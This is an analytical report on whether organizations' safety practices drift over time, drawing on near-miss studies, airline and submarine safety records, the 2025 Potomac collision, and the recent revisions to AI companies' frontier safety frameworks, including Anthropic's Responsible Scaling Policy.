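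Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this reaction in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In one experiment, people judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure about as favorably as one whose project had succeeded. In another, everyone received the same data on failures, but the group that also read about near misses felt safer and chose riskier options, even though the calculated risk was the same.

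Later work found the same pattern outside space missions. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public who had experienced a near miss with a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions afterward. According to an abstract by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time.

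They can also see it as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that, in the researchers' terms, a near miss looks "resilient" if people credit their precautions and "vulnerable" if they credit luck. Either view can be correct. If the main pump fails and the backup starts, the operators have learned that the backup works. But if the failure does no harm only because the tank happened to be empty, they have no reason to feel safer.

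Personality also plays a part. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* reports that 298 people's answers to a questionnaire about how they tend to interpret near misses helped predict their reactions to a fictional disaster scenario. An organization might therefore react differently to the same event under a new manager.

These experiments establish a mechanism that could weaken safeguards. Because the researchers controlled who learned of a near miss, they could separate its effect from other causes. But the experiments mostly tested single decisions by individuals, who had no safety department to correct them and no record of earlier near misses to consult. They don't show how quickly an organization's precautions weaken, or whether its accident rate rises as a result.

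### Do organizations learn from failure?

Even if people learn little from near misses, they may learn from disasters. Rocket launches are a good test because they fail often and in public. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. Desai said that knowledge from failure "stuck around for years", while knowledge from success was often fleeting.

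The finding would support lasting improvement after failure and forgetting during long runs of success. But the usual method for such studies has a serious flaw. Researchers count each organization's past successes and failures, then estimate how both counts affect the chance that the next attempt fails. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied this method to 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure. The method showed strong learning from failure, even though no learning was possible.

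Grouping the attempts by the number of earlier failures shows why this happens. The first group runs from the first attempt to the first failure, the second from the next attempt to the second failure, and so on. Because a failure ends each completed group, it always comes when the number of earlier successes is highest for that group. The next group starts with a success unless two failures happen in a row. With this method, the pattern looks as if successes make people careless and failures make them careful.

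A second problem makes the false result look reliable. Each cumulative count includes all earlier outcomes, so the usual test of statistical significance doesn't apply. In Bennett and Snyder's random data, results that should occur by chance 5% of the time occurred closer to half the time.

Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. The standard method seemed to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the transplants. Their own method tests whether a recent death affects the next few operations. Among 111,719 transplants, about 1% of patients died within a day. After such a death, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day. Deaths further back generally had no association with the outcome.

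Bennett and Snyder name Madsen and Desai's work among the studies that used similar methods, but they say their own results do not necessarily refute it, because each study adds its own controls. Their criticism has been influential. The Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) announced a prize for Bennett and Snyder's paper, and the committee wrote that the flaw they identified had shaped the conclusions of a whole literature.

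Their alternative detects short-lived caution better than permanent lessons. If a death in 1995 led a hospital to adopt a better procedure and keep it, operations years later would be safer too, and comparing the next few patients with later ones would miss most of the benefit. The method also removes changes shared by all hospitals in a given year, including any lesson that spread nationwide. And people may learn less from a death soon after a transplant than from an exploded rocket, which engineers can spend months investigating. It is still unclear whether organizations learn lasting lessons from their own failures, and Madsen and Desai's comparison of how long the lessons last needs a new test with a sounder method.

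### Hours, months and decades

The changes in these studies happen at very different speeds:

| Change | Time it takes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hand hygiene drops when staff are busiest | Hours | Swings with workload |
| Pizza stores lose know-how | Within 18 months | Forgetting without upkeep |
| Drug factories slip between inspections | Time between visits | Forgetting without upkeep |
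| Drug companies' extra testing fades | Within eight years | Part of a cycle |
| A heart unit keeps infections low | About a year | Lasting improvement |
| Launch organizations retain lessons of failure | Years | Lasting improvement, disputed |

None of these studies shows a hazard rate that rises over decades, and we can't infer one by extrapolating from the faster changes. A nurse who skips handwashing during a rush can wash normally an hour later. A drug factory whose quality slips for two years between inspections and recovers at each one has the same average quality in its thirtieth year as in its tenth.

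Danger can rise over decades only if upkeep gets weaker. The interval between inspections might grow from three years to four and then six, just as the interval between greasings grew at Alaska Airlines. Each change would let the factory's safeguards deteriorate further before anyone corrected them. Researchers who want to find slow decay should record the frequency and quality of upkeep, as well as the condition of the safeguards between visits.

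### Why a rising accident rate is hard to see

The direct approach would be to count serious accidents over decades and see whether they become more frequent. If 100 organizations each had a 1% chance of a serious accident per year in one decade and 2% in the next, they would have, on average, 10 accidents in the first decade and 20 in the second. A standard test for an increase, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, would detect this doubling only about half the time.

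If the chance of an accident doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the 100 organizations would have about one accident in the first decade and two in the second, and the same test would detect the change about 2% of the time. The test can never detect an increase from four or fewer accidents in total, because even if the risk had not changed, all four would fall in the second decade one time in 16, which is too often to meet the standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling, researchers would have to follow about 2,000 organizations for 20 years, but neither the nuclear power industry nor the rocket launch industry has that many operators.

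In a small, dangerous industry, a count that shows no increase is therefore weak evidence against safety decay. The calculation also assumes that the organizations and their work stay comparable for 20 years, which is rarely true.

Near misses help because they are more common. If each accident in the safer example came with 100 near misses, a doubling would raise the number of near misses from about 100 to about 200 per decade, too large an increase to mistake for chance. But this works only if the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same and people report the same share of near misses in both decades. Pilots' reports of near-collisions, for example, rose and fell with their immunity from prosecution.

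Even if a plant reports every near miss, the count may not show that a backup is deteriorating. Suppose the main pump fails 1,000 times and the backup prevents an accident 99% of the time. That makes 990 near misses and 10 accidents. If the backup gets worse and works only 98% of the time, accidents double to 20, while near misses fall slightly to 980. Near misses show how often the main pump fails, but a small plant could wait decades for enough accidents to show how reliable the backup is. Its operators can find out much sooner by switching off the main pump during a planned test and seeing whether the backup starts.

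## Which organizations have stayed safe for decades, and how?

A drop in danger can be obvious where accidents used to be common, even though a rise is hard to see where they are rare. Airline passengers and US submarine crews face much smaller risks now than they did in the 1960s. These gains have lasted for decades, so safety does not have to decline as an organization ages.

### Fifty years of safer flying

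Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die as a result. They included deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT's *Study* (2024) gives their figures:

| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
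| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every decade. A passenger in the last period was about 39 times as safe as one in the first.

These figures rule out a law that every industry becomes more dangerous as it ages. They don't show that every airline improved, and Alaska Airlines was stretching its greasing intervals in the 1990s while the worldwide risk was falling. They also don't show that old safeguards held up, because new ones could have more than made up for any decline. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, but the study measured deaths and did not test explanations for the trend.

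The figures also measure danger per boarding, not per year as a hazard rate does. If airlines halve the risk of each flight but fly twice as many, the number of crashes stays the same. Passengers care mostly about the risk per boarding, but a regulator who wants to avoid any disaster next year also has to consider traffic.

Airline safety varied widely between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In the two safer groups, a passenger's risk of death in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. The risk in the third group had also roughly halved, but it was still 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. The figures for the two safer groups depend on very few events. Of the 153 passengers who died in those groups, 123 were on one China Eastern flight, and without that crash the groups' death rate would have been a fifth as high.

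The official counts for 2025 differ on whether fatal accidents became more common. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight, up from seven in 2024. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted four, down from ten, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. ICAO counts only scheduled flights, while IATA includes some unscheduled flights but leaves out accidents that cause little damage. Numbers this small also vary a lot by chance. If the expected number stayed at six a year, IATA's average for 2021–2025, about one year in four would still have eight or more.

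Both organizations found that more people died in 2025. Flight Safety Foundation reports that ICAO's total rose from 296 to 387, and that a single Air India crash caused 260 of those deaths. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers that year, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026), so about one person died per 13 million boardings. That is close to Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022, although the definitions differ. Even with an exceptionally deadly crash, 2025 was far safer than a typical year in the 1970s.

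Over a longer period, the fatal accident rate reported by IATA fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate for all accidents has declined much less, averaging 1.27 per million flights over the last five years and 1.31 over the last ten (IATA, 2026). ICAO's accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2.

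Safety has probably improved somewhat even though IATA's accident rate is nearly flat. An event generally counts as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, and repairs cost more each year, so less serious events now qualify.

Airlines also face new dangers that older safeguards did not address. IATA's reports of false GPS signals that could mislead aircraft rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. An airline that kept its 2005 safeguards unchanged would be less safe today, even though none of them had worn out.

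### Submarines after the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the US submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, and all 129 people aboard died. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were substandard at the same rate, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints in total.

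At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the pipes.

Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out of submarines and to make sure the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programs handle fires, weapons and reactors. SUBSAFE covers every part that affects either task, and the Navy certifies a submarine for unrestricted operations only after checking the design, materials, construction and testing of those parts.

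Three offices share authority over the certificate. A program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. A technical authority sets the requirements, and only its engineers can approve an exception, so a program manager who is running late cannot relax a requirement alone. A safety and quality office audits the work. The program manager presents the case for certification with the other two in the room, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

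The case has to rest on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and pressure-test results signed by whoever did the work. A part without its record does not pass, however good the workmanship. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Some trace the metal back to its source, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), an article from the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships.

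Certification also has to be kept up. Anyone who later works on a covered part must record the job, and the Navy must restore the part to its certified condition. Scheduled inspections check for wear from use, age and the sea. Alaska's jackscrew needed similar upkeep, but Alaska's mechanics did not have to record their wear measurements.

The Navy audits both its submarines and the organizations that work on them, including its own headquarters. In *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea describes an audit every two years for each outside firm permitted to work aboard submarines. A firm loses that permission if the results are poor. Each organization also audits itself before the Navy's auditors arrive, so the Navy can compare the two sets of findings to see how well the organization knows its own faults.

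Everyone in the program, from new workers to three-star admirals, takes yearly training and has to pass an exam. Sullivan describes a video about the *Thresher* and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, after which the instructor reminds the audience that people were dying as it happened. The training preserves a memory that would otherwise be lost as people retire. In *Combating the Curse of Complacency* (Taylor, 2018), Joe Yurso, who was on watch at the shipyard when the *Thresher* sank, says that nobody still working for the Navy lived through the loss.

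### What 63 years without a loss can prove

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years from 1963 to 2026. It has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine. If the old rate still applied, the chance of losing none would be exp(−21), or less than one in a billion.

The Navy did lose one uncertified submarine, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA later described the cause as unknown. Leaving out the *Scorpion* therefore slightly favors the program, but counting it barely changes the comparison, since one loss is still far fewer than 21.

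A bigger problem is that the two periods differ in more ways than SUBSAFE. The earlier one included two world wars, when the Navy trained crews quickly and worked them hard. Most submarines at the time ran on diesel engines and batteries, and the Navy has since replaced them with newer nuclear submarines. The size of the fleet also changed, and a smaller fleet would lose fewer submarines even if each one were no safer.

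Even if, after allowing for all this, the fair comparison is one loss every 12 years, a quarter of the old rate, the chance of 63 years without a loss would be only about 0.5%. Submarines therefore very likely became safer, but it is much less certain how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE.

The record is weaker evidence about how safe submarines are now. By the usual 95% standard, 63 years without a loss rules out only a steady loss rate above about 5% a year, or one loss every 20 years on average. At that rate, the chance of no losses in 63 years would be about exp(−3), or 5%.

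The record is also consistent with slow decay. If the risk of losing a submarine had been 0.2% a year in 1963 and had doubled every 15 years since, it would now be about 3.7% a year, more than 18 times as high, and the Navy would still have had a 47% chance of losing none. To find out whether safety is decaying, one would have to examine the condition of the safeguards.

### The Navy's slippage in the 1980s

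In the 1980s, the Navy found that SUBSAFE had slipped. According to Sullivan, NAVSEA ordered a thorough review of the program in 1984 and set up the independent safety and quality office the following year. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and a number of SUBSAFE components failed. A group of senior engineers then examined the sites that built and repaired submarines, and their work became more urgent after the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986. They found that past success had made people complacent, and that some had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

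SUBSAFE was then just over 20 years old and had never lost a certified submarine. Theories of drift predict this pattern, in which success weakens the safeguards that produced it. But the Navy began its review before *Challenger* and without a sinking to prompt it, so organizations can detect and challenge drift while it is under way.

Sullivan's testimony is good evidence that standards slipped, since an admiral has little reason to invent complacency in his own program. It is weaker evidence that the Navy fixed the problem. He describes the new office and the lessons of the review, including that safety staff need enough authority to withstand outside pressure, but he gives no before-and-after audit results to show how far standards recovered.

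He also worried about the future. Faced with staff cuts and an aging workforce, NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but so many left that it gained only about 300, and the cuts continued. Duryea listed shrinking budgets, short memories and fraud among the threats to the program. Fraud is especially dangerous to a system that depends on signed records, because a falsely signed record looks valid until somebody tests the part.

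### Two agencies short of money

Lasting safety does not seem to require a military budget like SUBSAFE's. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compared two civilian agencies that were chronically short of money, NASA and the FAA. NASA lost two space shuttles, while the US air traffic control system, which the FAA runs, mostly stayed safe despite staff shortages and aging equipment. Vaughan had watched controllers work at four facilities in New England at various times between 2000 and 2017.

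She attributes the difference to how each agency handles disagreement. At NASA, concerns had to pass up a hierarchy, and engineers could lose their say as the concerns moved up. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked for satellite photographs of the damaged wing. The manager in charge rejected the requests, in some cases because they had not gone through the proper channels.

Air traffic controllers share the same job and training, and they argue all day. Each must hand aircraft over to colleagues, who can reply "unable" if they are too busy to take them. Controllers have a union and, since the 1990s, a legal right to help design new technology and working arrangements. Vaughan calls this a heterarchy, an organization in which people with different views work out decisions together instead of simply receiving them from above. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers*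 (2022), she adds that controllers learn to spot small anomalies and correct them before they grow.

Her main example of repair is a radar facility that the FAA opened in 2004 to combine controllers from Boston and from Manchester, New Hampshire. They had worked elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms. The new control room was bright, and so large that they struggled to hear one another and supervisors could not reach them quickly. The Manchester controllers received Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's harder airspace, which caused resentment. The first two who trained for that airspace failed.

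A group of managers, union representatives and controllers from both places worked out changes. They split the ring of supervisors' desks in the middle of the room into two smaller rings with more exits. They divided the airspace so that some sectors belonged to one team and others to both, and tied pay to the difficulty of the airspace each person could handle. The facility became a model for later mergers.

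The Boston case shows that an organization can notice a new danger and fix it without a crash. But it is a weak explanation of why air traffic control outperformed NASA, because Vaughan compares only two agencies, and they differ in many ways besides how they handle disagreement. Controllers guide standard aircraft thousands of times a day and quickly see the results of their decisions. NASA was flying an experimental vehicle, and *Challenger*'s last launch was only the program's 25th. With so little practice, NASA might have failed under any structure.

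### The collision over the Potomac

Air traffic control later had a disaster too. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

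The helicopter was following a published route along the river that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. According to the NTSB analysis that Homendy (2026) presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a helicopter that kept to the eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway. To keep helicopters and planes apart, controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot looks out for the other aircraft and stays clear of it.

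That night, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight, but had not positively identified it. Poor radio reception cut out the word "circling," which would have told the crew that the jet was turning toward a different runway. The controller later told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that part of the message. The helicopter was flying above its altitude limit, and the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be off.

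Controllers had known about the danger for years. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its rules used the term only for places on the ground.

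The FAA's data also contained warnings. Its records show 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on the river routes came within 500 feet of an airplane. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several near collisions during that time. FAA rules also required a yearly review of the route, but the agency could not produce a record of any.

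Part of the danger had existed from the start, because the FAA never designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, but other parts had grown. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a "gradual normalization" of visual separation as the main way of managing mixed traffic, and adds that growing traffic and airline schedules wore down safety margins. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller both jobs. The NTSB thinks this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk.

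The collision supports part of Vaughan's explanation. By 2025, this part of air traffic control looked much like the NASA she described. Controllers in Washington recognized the hazard and proposed a repair, as controllers in Boston had, but the managers who could move the route did not act. The tower's working group was informal and had no power over the route, whereas the Boston group included managers and could change the room. Some former staff also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

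It also shows a danger in the improvisation that Vaughan admires. The New England controllers would ask, "How can we make this work here?", and in Boston their improvisation led to a redesign. A manager in Washington described how controllers coped with too much traffic by "making it work," which the NTSB considers part of the problem. Because the controllers' skill kept aircraft apart each day, managers could put off changing the route.

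Lack of money explains less than one might expect. The tower had fewer controllers than its target, but the NTSB found enough on duty that night for the supervisor to split the two jobs, which the supervisor did not do.

Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most accident histories, because the controllers had named the spot long before the accident and much of the data came from automatic records. Comparison is still a problem, because similar conditions existed in places where nobody had crashed. After the collision, the FAA examined helicopter routes at other airports and found hazards there too.

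### Normal accidents or high reliability?

Air traffic control was an early example in the long debate over whether organizations can run dangerous technology safely. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied it along with a power company and Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations, meaning that they do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that people in such organizations treat each small failure as a possible sign of a larger one.

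*Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989) summarizes a World Bank workshop where La Porte and Rochlin presented papers. It concluded that these organizations had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary of safe operation. So Rasmussen, whose map of work is a main source for the idea of drift, accepted that some organizations don't drift. The summary also warned that organizational failures elsewhere were increasing at an alarming rate. But in aviation, at least, the risk to passengers kept falling.

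Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic, and the two sides disagree most clearly about backups and authority. High-reliability researchers think that a second pump or a second person checking the work makes a system safer. Perrow thought that backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take more risk. He also saw a contradiction, because unexpected combinations of faults require the people on site to think for themselves, while fast-spreading trouble requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately. The Berkeley group replied that carrier crews do both by deferring to expertise instead of formal rank when the pace picks up.

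The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the records. The case had seemed to favor the high-reliability school, because the military had money, discipline and constant training, and no weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the signal to take off for war instead. Pilots in nuclear-armed fighters were heading for takeoff when an officer drove toward them, flashing his car's lights to stop them.

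In another of Sagan's cases, a backup created a new way for a war to start by mistake. The Air Force kept a B-52 in the air near Thule, Greenland, to watch over an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the station, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

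A high-reliability theorist can answer that people caught the error at Volk Field, which is what reliable organizations do. But a near miss should be judged by whether a safeguard or luck prevented the disaster, and Volk Field depended on a man happening to reach the runway in time, which is a poor safeguard. Sagan's evidence therefore shows that the arsenal was less safe than its record suggested, but it does not give an accident rate or show whether the rate was rising.

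The theories conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. The accidents Perrow considered inevitable may still be rare, and the Berkeley researchers claimed that some organizations have very few accidents, not that they will never have one. Both theories are therefore consistent with a low, steady hazard rate.

Airline travel became about 39 times as safe while air traffic grew, which counts against the stronger view that complex, tightly linked systems cannot become much safer. But airlines have advantages that nuclear forces lack. They operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators often publish what went wrong.

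The Potomac collision fits neither theory neatly. The garbled radio calls, the altimeter errors and the overloaded controller combined in the way Perrow describes. But people could recognize that 75 feet was too little space without foreseeing that combination. Controllers had already said that the route was dangerous, and the FAA had the power to move it.

### What the lasting successes have in common

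Safety offices and reporting systems do not by themselves separate success from failure. The FAA had a formal safety management system, and since 2004 a separate office had overseen its air traffic controllers. Controllers filed 520 voluntary safety reports about the Washington airport between 2011 and 2023. The contrast with SUBSAFE is clearer in what happens when a safeguard is missing:

| Situation | SUBSAFE | Helicopter route before 2025 |
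|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a check is missing | The Navy withholds the certificate | The route stayed open |
| A specialist objects | Certification stops until someone resolves it | Managers could reject the proposal without explanation |
| The work departs from the standard | A technical authority decides on each exception | Workarounds became routine |
| Time passes without an accident | Audits and training continue | No record of the yearly reviews |

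Under the Navy's program, a submarine cannot return to unrestricted service until the paperwork is done, so the people who want it at sea have a reason to do it. On the Potomac, nobody faced consequences for neglect until the collision. This difference matters in the model of upkeep because the force that restores the margin has to keep working when recent experience gives no cause for concern.

Lasting success also seems to require that warnings reach someone who can act on them. The Boston controllers could rearrange the room, and SUBSAFE organizations have to report significant problems so that others can prevent them. Near Washington, by contrast, helicopter operators often did not know they had triggered collision alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no regular way of telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

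A third condition is that people keep improving the technology as well as the routines. Collision-avoidance systems helped airlines, and the Navy made its submarines better able to recover from flooding. Better equipment can make up for some human lapses, but only if organizations adopt it. The NTSB had recommended for years that certain aircraft carry equipment that displays nearby traffic, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. According to a simulation of the Potomac collision, such equipment would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

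Accident investigation helps too, but is not enough. IATA found that countries completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations. Africa had both the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the group of former Soviet states had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and still had far more accidents per flight than North Asia, which completed 67%.

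### Survivors are a selected sample too

Choosing organizations because they stayed safe is as risky as choosing them because they failed. Suppose 100 organizations each face a 3% chance of disaster every year for 63 years. About 15 will escape by luck alone. A researcher who visits those 15 will find drills, checklists and people who take safety seriously. The researcher might conclude that these prevented disaster, even though the other 85 may have had the same drills and checklists.

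This objection affects the three records to different degrees. It hardly affects the airline figures, because Barnett and Reig Torra counted deaths worldwide, including those on airlines that no longer exist. It affects SUBSAFE more than the airline figures but less than the third record. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop in losses, since the comparison is with the same Navy before the program, but people study SUBSAFE because it succeeded. The board that investigated the *Columbia* disaster named it as one of three programs NASA could learn from, and would not have listed programs with similar rules and worse results.

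The objection is most serious for the high-reliability studies, because the researchers picked organizations with good records. Picking them this way also lets a defender of the theory explain away any failure by saying that the organization must have already stopped being highly reliable. Someone could say this of air traffic control after the Potomac collision, and the theory would then be as hard to refute as the claim that everything fails eventually.

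A fair test would first rate organizations on these conditions and then follow every organization, including those with poor ratings. IATA's audit program comes fairly close. Airlines on its safety audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on it. The audits may have prevented some accidents, but richer airlines with newer aircraft may also be more likely to join and pass. The effect of the audits would be easier to judge if countries made them compulsory at different times, for reasons unrelated to their safety records.

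## Are AI companies' safety practices eroding?

AI companies are too young for anyone to calculate their long-run accident rate, as Barnett and Reig Torra did for airlines. But they have put many of their safeguards in writing. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies keep revising these documents, which leaves a dated record of what they promised and when they changed those promises.

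### The case for drift

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure, even if nobody in them is negligent. They compare the companies with the organizations behind *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and find the same four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay. People who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
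- **False assurance from past success.** A model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, so the company concludes that both the model and the tests were sound.
- **Structural secrecy.** Division of labor separates the people who learn of a problem from those who could act on it.
- **Weakening outside oversight.** Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees helped to certify Boeing's aircraft.

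These mechanisms work through safety procedures, so a company could complete every test in its framework and still drift. NASA's engineers similarly followed procedure when they reviewed O-ring damage, yet they kept accepting it.

The evidence that this is happening now is weaker than the argument. As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned from AI companies and said publicly that the companies had put products ahead of safety. They knew the companies well, but they are not a representative group, because colleagues who thought the standards were holding had no reason to resign in protest. Barkett and colleagues also cite the review of 33 studies of normalized deviance as a sign that the mechanisms operate in any organization managing risk under competition, but it covered only papers that already applied the concept.

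The fourth mechanism has a different problem, which is that oversight of AI barely existed a few years ago and so cannot have eroded much. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". They argue more convincingly that the expertise to judge the newest models builds up inside the companies, so outsiders may fall further behind every year even if no regulator relaxes a rule.

They acknowledge the main weakness in their argument, which is that the resignations and the revised frameworks fit normalization of deviance but also fit organizations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They also concede that AI companies discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

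### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. Revisions should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a worrying test result, if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalizing deviance. Barkett and colleagues also expect normalization to make the wording more permissive over time and to entrench clauses that let a company relax when its rivals do.

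The timing and direction of a rule change can suggest different answers about whether safety practices are eroding. A company may loosen a rule for good reason after finding that it overestimated a danger, or tighten one only because a rival did.

The timing of revisions is also hard to interpret, because competitors make important moves so often. If they release a major model once a month on average, at random times, about 63% of all days (1 − exp(−1)) fall within a month after a release. Most revisions would then seem to follow a competitor's move even if companies ignored one another. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists 19 labelled revisions by seven companies. At least 16 of them would have to come within a month after a release for the pattern to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Nobody has published a count of how many did.

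The reasons that companies give are more informative than dates alone, though companies choose which reasons to publish.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than it could follow the safety procedures for them, the company would pause training, delay release, or both.

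Zhu traces the first loosening to version 2.0, in October 2024. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and two senior officials could approve temporary measures. Anthropic did not mention this change in its account of the revision.

The same revision broadened the clause about competitors. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could relax them if another company had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

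A narrower promise to pause remained in place until February 24, 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0. The company no longer implies that it will stop if it cannot keep risks acceptable. It moved some demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards for future models, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

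Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety policy is competition. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Its other reason is that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

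In return, Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report will cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. It did not lower any safeguard already in use.

Anthropic lost some trust because of the change. According to Williams and Freund, critics complain that the company made its promise to pause look more binding than it was and failed to correct that impression. Others argue that the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

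Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promises and skip the reports, and they point out that Anthropic still assesses its own work. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

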